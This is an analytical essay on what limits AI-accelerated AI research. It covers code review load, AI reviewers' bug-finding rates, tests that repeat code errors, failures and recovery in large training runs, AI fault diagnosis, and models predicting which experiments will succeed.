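Suppose an engineer spends 15% of a 40-hour week, or six hours, reviewing colleagues' changes. If everyone's output rises eightfold and reviewers keep their old pace, review takes 48 hours, or 120% of the week. To keep review at six hours, engineers could spend only an eighth as long on each change. Engineers who no longer type code can spend more time on review, but even at 24 hours a week, they would have only half as long for each change as before.

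Delays start well before reviewers run out of hours. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random, the average time from submitting a change to finishing its review is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of changes the team can review per day, and λ is the number that arrive per day. If the team can review ten a day and eight arrive, a change takes half a day to get through review. With 9.5 arrivals it takes two days, and with ten or more the backlog keeps growing. In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026) describes a similar jump at his software company, Assembled. After its engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and the company merged only slightly more changes.

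The eightfold figure in the example is Anthropic's own, for lines of code merged per engineer. It overstates the productivity gain but is more relevant to review, because someone or something has to read those lines. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Reviewing the fixes at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

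### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. The company also tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs.

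Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. If it caught ten serious bugs and also flagged 90 harmless pieces of code, engineers who spent ten minutes on each comment would need about 17 hours to find the bugs, which would probably be worth it. With 990 false alarms, the share of bugs caught would be the same, but engineers would need about 167 hours.

The reviewer would have missed the other two thirds. This matters less if people keep reading the code as before, because the reviewer then only adds to what they catch. If the reviewer replaces them, Anthropic also needs to know whether it catches the bugs that people used to catch, and a sample of past incidents doesn't include those.

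### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had caught a bug before the merge, and in the other half, people found the bug only after the merge. The AI reviewer saw the project as it stood at the time and wasn't told that there was a bug. It succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

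The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

Together, people and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. By design, people had caught half of them, and Opus 5 adds 64.2% of the other half. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed 14% together instead of nearly 18%, so the bugs that people miss are also somewhat harder for Opus 5. The combined figure assumes that people review as carefully as before, which they may not do if they know that Opus 5 has already checked the change. Without any human review, the share of missed bugs would rise from 18% to 28%.

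Even a better reviewer may not offset the growth in code. If these rates applied to all bugs, and AI-written code had as many bugs per line as human code, Opus 5 alone, reviewing eight times as much code, would miss 4.5 times as many bugs as human reviewers used to (8 × 28.1% compared with 50%). This calculation is only illustrative, because the 50% comes from the benchmark's design and isn't the rate at which people really miss bugs.

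The AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from a large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the wider project or run the code, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. AI reviewers may have the same trouble with an AI laboratory's private training code. The benchmark also can't measure how much time engineers would lose to false alarms, because it counts only known bugs.

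*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer as a way to check code that nobody should assume is correct. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that it reviews every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. ZenML's summary of OpenAI's work, *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex*, reports that developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests most comments are at least worth considering, but developers also accept trivial suggestions, and the figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

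The evidence that AI reviewers save human time is weaker. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not finish sooner. They also cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) mentions other studies in which the number of comments rose but the wait did not get shorter. Newer models find more bugs, but this saves human reviewers little time if they still read both the whole change and the AI's comments.

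Companies save more time by skipping human review for some changes. Assembled's automated reviewer approves low-risk changes by itself, and Wang calls the early results very promising.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed this shift at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90% of the changes.

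| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Output per developer therefore rose 2.09-fold. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, since everyone's output was rising. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, which they couldn't clearly distinguish from zero.

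The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore reviewed about twice as many changes. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The number of changes with no written human comment roughly quadrupled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the data can't show how many.

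Review didn't get faster. AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up partly by doing more human review but mostly by leaving a larger share of changes to automated review.

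He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%, but it is a weak measure of quality because more lenient checks also raise it. Counting reversals misses bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

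Open-source AI projects show a similar limit on human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Multiplying the growth in code by the change in comments per line suggests that people write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, across far more code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

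### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether extra code becomes software people can use. In a sample of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40%. The total increase was 140% with interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But these developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

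In a working-paper summary, Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the constant-elasticity formula from the compute debate, this gives ρ = −3. With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26x, however much work the AI does. Different weights would give a different ceiling, so the 1.26x figure may be close to the 30% rise in releases only by coincidence.

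Review can't explain the whole gap. Someone also has to decide what belongs in a release, try it out and prepare it for users, and each release may now contain more new code. The gap could also be smaller in research, because a laboratory can learn from an experiment without releasing its code, though it still needs the result to be correct. More releases alone don't make software more useful. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

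### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

AI can also write the tests, but these can replace much of the human checking only if they contain the right answer for each input. That answer is hard to determine, and programmers call its source the test oracle. *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote for seven sets of programming problems. In each set, about 80% or more of the errors were wrong expected answers, and few came from unsuitable inputs.

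A model that has just written faulty code may repeat the mistake in the test's expected answer, for example because it misunderstood the task, and the test then passes. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example with a function that compares two pieces of text. The function should return "true" for a certain pair, but a faulty version returns "false". A model that saw the faulty version wrote a test that required "false".

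Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests written before and after the code, using five models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They had the models solve short Python problems and kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code revealed 14% of the faults, and even those written before any code revealed only 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. Both rates would be higher for ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed faults that were easy to find, and larger models might do better.

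The usual measures of test quality don't reveal the problem. As *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, a test with a wrong expected answer passes on the faulty code and counts as covering it. If somebody later fixes the bug, the test fails, and the fix looks like the mistake. Writing expected answers from a description of the task helps, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), but people still have to check them.

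An AI reviewer can also repeat the author's mistake. According to Trębacz, OpenAI's code writer and reviewer are part of the same Codex model. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. Yang and colleagues saw reviewers accept misleading descriptions and code comments, which an AI author would normally write along with the code. Their results can't show how often a model misses its own mistakes, because many of the code changes they studied date from before AI agents existed.

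A laboratory can reduce the overlap by writing tests before the code, or by using a different model as the reviewer. A person can also work out a few expected answers by hand, which may take minutes even when reading the code would take hours.

### Is research code harder to check?

When product code fails, a page doesn't load or customers complain, and engineers can usually go back to the previous version. A bug in research code may only change a number, with no crash to show that something is wrong. If test questions end up in the training data, for example, a model scores a few points higher, which is what the researcher hoped to see. The researcher can't check the score against the right answer, because the purpose of the experiment was to find it.

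Silent bugs can also last a long time. The ignored setting in the NanoGPT speedrun went unnoticed for months, although many people were competing to improve the code. A bug that makes a good idea look bad may never be found, since people rarely return to ideas they have dropped. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws which reach a trained model are expensive to correct, because the developer must retrain the model, and that some may be undetectable.

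Researchers have checks that most product engineers lack. They can rerun an old method to see whether it reproduces the known result, or train a model on randomly shuffled labels, where a score above chance on fresh examples suggests a leak. A real improvement should usually survive a second run and a somewhat larger model. But these checks use experiment compute. A control run as large as the original doubles the amount an experiment uses, so a lab that saves reviewers' time this way needs more chips.

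Research code is also easier to review in one respect, because much of it is temporary. Nobody has to maintain a script written for a single experiment, so reviewers can ignore its style and structure and look only for errors that would change the result. The code that loads data, trains models and calculates scores needs more care because many experiments share it. None of the measurements of AI reviewers covers research code separately. Anthropic's figure of one third and He and colleagues' figures on reversals both come from product bugs, so they can't show whether AI review is good enough for research, where users wouldn't report the bugs it missed.

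Some researchers have already stopped reading most of the code that AI writes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says he barely looks at raw code any more. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay, argues that people will remain a bottleneck as long as they are accountable for the result, because a machine can't take responsibility. But a person can be accountable for code without reading every line. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick some of a laboratory's projects and ask the people in charge to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't, any release that depends on the work would have to wait. Nobody has yet shown that such audits would catch important bugs.

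How much time people should spend reading the code also depends on how long the run takes. Spending a day checking the code for a 100-day training run adds 1% to the wait and could save months. For a five-minute experiment, a day of checking would take longer than running the experiment a hundred times, so it makes more sense to run it first and read the code only if the result looks important.

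## Failed training runs: finding the fault and saving the compute

Checking the code can't prevent every failed run, because chips break and some faults appear only when thousands of machines work together. A failed run wastes compute, since the chips have to repeat the work, and delays the researcher's result. An agent that finds the fault sooner can reduce both the waste and the delay.

### How runs waste compute

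Large training runs are fragile because their chips depend on each other. Each chip processes part of the data, and they all exchange results before starting the next step, so one chip that stops or slows down holds up the rest. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, so that a failed run can resume from there instead of starting over.

| Problem | What happens | What it wastes |
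|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A chip, cable or server fails and the run stops | Work since the last checkpoint, plus the time to restart |
| Slow machine | One machine lags and the others wait for it at every step | Part of every chip's time until somebody notices |
| Diverging training | The loss shoots up or becomes an invalid number | Work done since the training went wrong |
| Misconfigured job | A wrong setting stops the run, often at launch, or slows it down | Start-up time, another wait for chips, or speed |
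| Silent bug | The run finishes but doesn't test what the researcher intended | Up to the whole run, and any experiments that build on it |

The symptoms of a failure are often not enough to tell whether the user's code or the infrastructure caused it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted a month of failures in jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. In 62 cases, a program had tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The user's code was at fault in 41 of these, and hardware or other infrastructure in 21. Infrastructure was more often to blame for hangs, in which a run stops making progress without an error message, causing 21 of 26.

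Misconfigured jobs often fail early. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 428 failures on a cloud company's platform, in jobs that used 941 chips on average. About 21% of the jobs failed before training began, 58% crashed during training, and 17% hung or slowed down. A failure at launch wastes little computation, but the researcher may have to wait for chips again.

### Llama 3 and newer runs

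Meta published the most widely cited record of training-run failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its largest Llama 3 model trained on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, and over 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. At that rate, each GPU would account for only one interruption in about six years, but the run was interrupted often because it depended on 16,000 of them at once.

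Meta later published similar data for a job on about 32,000 GPUs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026).

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Connections inside the server (PCIe) | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
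| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Wrong calculations without an error message | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 104 (25%) | 230 (34%) |

The percentages are calculated from the counts. The Llama 3 report gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, which doesn't match its count of 148. In both jobs, Meta attributes about 78% of the interruptions to hardware.

Despite interruptions, more than 90% of the elapsed time in Llama 3's training run went to useful training. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work. Divergence was hardly a problem either, as Meta saw few sudden jumps in the loss and never had to intervene to correct one.

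Newer runs lose even less time. The 32,000-GPU job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, and ByteDance reached up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. At 96%, eliminating every remaining interruption would add only about 4% more training.

Larger clusters have more to gain because they fail more often. If each chip fails as often as before, the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). At Llama 3's failure rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, and Meta reports one every 18 minutes. Recovery took 10 of those 18 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training.

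Meta's engineers then divided the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so when a GPU fails, only its group has to restart. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%, 1.8 times as much as before. The gain came from redesigning the training process so that a failure interrupts less of the training, not from quicker diagnosis.

### How much faster recovery saves

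A standard estimate of the share of time that interruptions waste is

waste = C/τ + τ/(2M) + R/M

C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, τ is the interval between checkpoints, M is the average time between failures, and R is the recovery time. The first term accounts for time spent saving, the second for repeated work, and the third for recovery. The second term uses τ/2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The formula works only while M is long compared with τ and R.

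Saving more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at

τ = √(2CM)

With Llama 3's M of 3.1 hours and an assumed C of one minute, the best interval is about 19 minutes. The table shows what happens if an agent then cuts recovery from 15 minutes to 5. Apart from M, these numbers are illustrative.

| Recovery time | Saving checkpoints | Repeating work | Recovering | Total waste |
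|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 18% |
| 5 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 13% |

Useful time rises from about 82% to 87%, so the laboratory gets about 7% more useful compute from the same chips. Epoch AI found that experiment compute grows three- to fourfold a year, and at that rate a 7% gain equals about three weeks of growth. Meta wasted less than 10% of its time, so its checkpoints, its recoveries or both must have taken less time than in this example.

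Reducing checkpoint overhead can save more compute than speeding up recovery. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. In the example, that would reduce the first two terms from more than 10% to about 1%.

Diagnosis is also only part of recovery. Wan and colleagues report that a failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Restarting a job on 10,000 GPUs then often takes more than 10 minutes, and faster diagnosis doesn't shorten that. To shorten the restart, ByteDance keeps a few spare machines ready to join the run.

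### Restarting without knowing the cause

An engineer doesn't always need to know why a machine failed before restarting the run. When ByteDance's system can't tell which machine caused a hang, it removes a whole group of machines (eight, for example), although usually only one or two are faulty. Losing a few healthy machines wastes much less compute than keeping 9,600 GPUs idle during an investigation.

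If removing machines, trying again and going back to an earlier version of the code all fail, the system repeats a smaller version of the job on groups of machines, dividing them up in two different ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. If the first division shows that the fault lies among machines 12 to 15, and the second that it lies among 1, 7, 13 and 19, machine 13 must be faulty, because it is the only one in both groups. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23% of the failures required this step.

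Repeated restarts work less well if the fault remains. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs that trained a model with 102 billion parameters in 2025. After a failure, Lablup's software tried to restart the job about every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts in 12 series. Four series (33%) succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours instead of 3.3. Twelve series are a small sample, and the two methods may have dealt with different faults. An agent that read the logs after the second failed attempt might have made many of the later attempts unnecessary.

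### Slow runs that count as useful time

A training run can make progress the whole time and still waste much of its compute. Meta's and ByteDance's measures of useful time don't capture this waste, because they count slow steps as training.

Lablup cites a study of training clusters in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. That is more than Meta's newer run lost to interruptions. The main causes were uneven division of the work and pauses while the software clears unused memory, both of which engineers can correct in the code. In another study, 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow machines, and these jobs took about 35% longer on average.

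Lablup's own cluster had similar problems. When the model's developers expanded the job from 16 servers to 60, throughput dropped from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267 until they changed how the work was divided. Correcting a mismatch between number formats made training 13.7% faster, and removing unnecessary padding from the calculations made it another 14.5% faster. Competition for access to the data files also made one training run take more than eight hours to start.

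ByteDance's engineers kept improving the code during two of their runs, making the chips 1.25 times as efficient as at the start in one run and 1.58 times in the other. Even the smaller gain is several times what they could have achieved by eliminating the remaining interruptions. An agent that finds out why a run is slow could therefore save more compute than one that only restarts crashed jobs, unless the engineers have already found the cause.

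### How language models diagnose a failure

A large job can produce several terabytes of logs a day, far more than a language model can read, so software has to select the relevant lines first. One such tool, L4, compares different jobs to discard messages unrelated to the failure, then looks for machines and training steps whose messages differ from the rest. It identifies the relevant messages with an F1 score of 87.3%, a measure that combines the share of its selections that are right with the share of relevant messages it finds. In 80% of cases, the faulty machine is among its top five candidates.

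L4 does this by matching patterns, without a language model. A Meta tool also does it without one, by working out which GPUs are waiting for which others and following the chain back to its source. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs, the Meta tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases, and it takes less than five seconds to analyse a job on 32,000 GPUs. A language model therefore has little room to improve on simpler tools for finding a broken machine.

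Finding the cause of a failure is harder. People had to analyse the logs in detail for 89.9% of the failures that Jiang and colleagues studied. A language model can compare the selected log lines with the source code, the manuals and reports of earlier failures, then suggest a cause. A model working as an agent can also test its explanation by rerunning a small version of the job with one setting changed.

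Fixed rules also become outdated. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on newly introduced chips, reports that new kinds of failure keep appearing on them. A language model may recognise a problem that nobody has written a rule for, but it may also invent a plausible explanation.

There is little evidence on how often language models get the diagnosis right. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system that combined a language model with fixed rules to improve accuracy, but criticise it for reading only logs and no other data from the running job. Nvidia's *Loom* (2026) describes a failure on 512 servers in which the language model traced errors on 507 of them to a few faulty servers. The model also suggested a cause for a 30% slowdown that had triggered no hardware alarms. These are individual cases, chosen to show what the system can do. *ARGUS* (2026), about a monitoring system for clusters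 of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. It describes this as preliminary experience and gives no error rate.

A study of another kind of computer system suggests that agents find the location of a fault more easily than its cause. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose faults in microservices, online services made up of many small programs. Agents that named the right program often couldn't explain how the fault had spread from it to others. Knowing the location may be enough to replace a broken server, but an engineer who has to correct a bug needs the explanation. The agents improved by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points when the researchers added safeguards against their most common mistakes, so better software around the model could help a lot.

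### Claude finds a debugging flag

Anthropic describes a case in which tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging flag was triggering the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally need two to three days.

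If those are eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster. It also found the cause and tested the solution, which goes further than locating a faulty machine. But Anthropic chose this example, and the two to three days are an estimate, since no person did the work. The company presents it as one of its most open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded at such tasks 76% of the time in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model.

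The two hours also don't show how much compute Claude saved. If the crashed jobs left their chips idle until the fix, another day or two of investigation would have wasted a lot of compute. Less would have been wasted if the engineers could have undone the upgrade at once and kept most of the jobs running while they looked for the cause, or if other jobs had used the free chips. Anthropic doesn't report which of these applied.

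Faster diagnosis may have done more to shorten researchers' waits than to save compute. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average diagnosis time of 34.7 hours for training failures that users had referred to a platform's support staff. One such failure would more than double the 30 hours of waiting in the invented research cycle. A two-hour diagnosis would remove most of that delay, even if other jobs kept the chips busy in the meantime.

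OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". It reports that staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor the training run, look for patterns in it and suggest fixes.

That shows OpenAI used agents on a real training run, but the announcement doesn't report how many faults they found, how much time they saved, or what happened when a suggested fix was wrong. OpenAI's later estimate that agents succeed on their own in 79% of monitoring tasks makes the claim more plausible, though monitoring a run is easier than repairing it.

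### Crashes or silent bugs?

Hardware, like code, can fail silently, because a chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, such errors or invalid numbers on seven servers caused 37 interruptions. Each took several hours to several days to trace. In one case, the fault had damaged 32 of 2 trillion parameters. Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

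A training program may format conversations differently from the way the finished model will receive them. The loss still falls, because the model is learning from the text it gets, so the fault can go unnoticed. Plumbline, Amazon's system for finding such problems, uses agents to run fixed checks and investigate any that fail. In September and October 2026, the agents found 61 problems in three training frameworks while preparing five models, and 32 of the problems were silent. A human reviewer approved the agents' plans and confirmed each finding.

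Plumbline relies on checks whose correct result is known in advance. Before loading a model, it fills every parameter with an invalid value, so that any parameter the loading program skips is easy to see. It also trains a model for one step with the learning rate set to zero, then exports it and checks that every parameter equals the original. These checks need far less compute than discovering the fault at the end of a long run.

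Tools that compare code with a trusted version are less useful when the code implements a new idea, because there is no trusted version yet. Checking only the model isn't enough either. *torchtest2* (2026) evaluated a tool that tests a model before training and found that it could not detect 15 of 18 known silent errors because they lay outside the model, such as in data handling or communication between chips. *TTrace* (2025) compares more of the training process. It detected all 11 silent bugs that its developers had recreated from past reports, plus three new ones.

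Silent bugs probably offer the larger saving, because they can make an entire run worthless. If interruptions waste 4% of a laboratory's compute and all runs are the same size, silent bugs waste more once they ruin over one run in 25. The loss grows if researchers drop a good idea or base further experiments on the wrong result. It could also grow as agents launch more runs with code that nobody has read. But some silent bugs only make a model slightly worse, and the result may still be useful.

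None of these studies measures how much compute silent bugs waste. They count bugs, mostly ones that someone had already found and reported. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in AI software had produced wrong results without a crash. Each bug counts once, whether it is rare or affects every user, so this figure is not the share of runs that gave wrong results.

In a study of 400 failed jobs at Microsoft, failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the total but used 81% of the GPU time because they came so late. Those jobs failed visibly, so the figure shows how much GPU time late discovery wastes, but not how common silent bugs are.

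A laboratory could measure the loss by choosing finished experiments at random and having agents or people repeat them with independently written code. Even repeating 100 would give only a rough estimate. If five were wrong, the true share of wrong experiments could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

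## Choosing which experiment to run: tests of AI research judgment

A lab also wastes compute on runs that finish without errors but test bad ideas. Suppose it has 100 ideas, 10 of them good, and enough chips to test 20. If it picks at random, it finds two good ideas on average. Now suppose a predictor, human or AI, flags 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. It flags 24 ideas, 6 good and 18 bad, so testing 20 of these at random finds five good ones on average. Without the predictor, the lab would need 50 tests to find as many. If every test uses the same amount of compute, the predictor lets the lab find as many good ideas as it would by picking at random with 2.5 times as many chips.

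In general, choosing among flagged ideas multiplies the success rate by

t / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of ideas that are good, t is the share of good ideas that the predictor flags, and f is the share of bad ideas that it flags by mistake. Here that is 0.6 / 0.24 = 2.5.

The predictor does not flag four of the ten good ideas. The figures in the table are for a laboratory that tests the flagged ideas first and then picks at random from the rest.

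| Tests the laboratory can afford | Good ideas found by random choice | Good ideas found with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 80 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

Good judgment is therefore most valuable where chips are scarce. A laboratory that can test everything doesn't need it.

### More ideas than anyone can test

AI makes it harder to choose which experiment to run because it adds to the options. Anthropic reports a surge of new ideas, tools and simulations from its staff, far more than the company can pursue. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in 2026. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as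 physical experiments and data collection.

The organisers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Many respondents also need a physical laboratory to test a hypothesis. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that researchers in computational fields can test their ideas entirely on a computer, but that access to compute still limits them.

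The survey didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were good. If AI adds 400 bad ideas to the list of 100, the same predictor flags 104 ideas, and 20 tests find about one good idea instead of five. If the new ideas are as good as the old ones, 20 tests still find only five, because a predictor that answers yes or no can't pick out the best ideas from a longer list. Gamble reports that nearly half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

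### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step in research than its own researchers had. It took real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments in these sessions when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each of these moments and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

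The judge preferred the model's suggestions 51% of the time when they came from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time when they came from Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the 64% and 20% rates imply that a model would win half of all comparisons only if the researchers could have done better on about two thirds of their decisions.

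Hindsight probably exaggerates both figures. A sensible choice can fail through bad luck and then count as a detour. The judge also knows how the researcher's choice turned out but has to imagine the result of the model's untried suggestion. It therefore compares the suggestion with a known failure at a detour and with a known success at a strong moment. Anthropic used the strong moments to check whether the judge was biased. The 20% shows that a Claude judge doesn't automatically prefer Claude's answers, but it doesn't rule out a milder preference.

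The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129, which is probably a real improvement, though its size is uncertain. To benefit from the model's suggestions, a researcher would have to recognise when they are better than her own plan. If she always followed them, she would also give up many good decisions of her own.

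### Predicting results before the run

Predictions about experiments are easier to check, because someone can run the experiment. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The 1,585 test pairs came from conference papers. Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, got about half of them right. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs and able to search earlier papers got 77% right.

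Each model judged every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. A model guessing at random each time would score about 25%, so the ordinary models' scores may understate their ability.

Twenty-five experts also judged 45 difficult pairs from language research, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the margin is uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a researcher would spend choosing her next project.

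Wen and colleagues took several precautions against leaks and shortcuts. At least one idea in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. Since papers usually report that their new method beats older ones, a system could score well by always choosing the newer idea, but accuracy didn't depend on which idea was newer. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system either. On a small set of unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time. That figure is probably closer to what a laboratory could expect than the 77%.

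*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results matched or beat much larger ones at this kind of comparison. The paper doesn't measure how much such a model would help researchers who used it to shortlist ideas.

Newer models need less special training to predict experimental results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 269 changes would alter the score on eight past data-science contests. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea,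 or 70% for Opus 5.5. Its top choice from 100 ideas would then be about as good as the best of 16 ideas chosen at random and tested.

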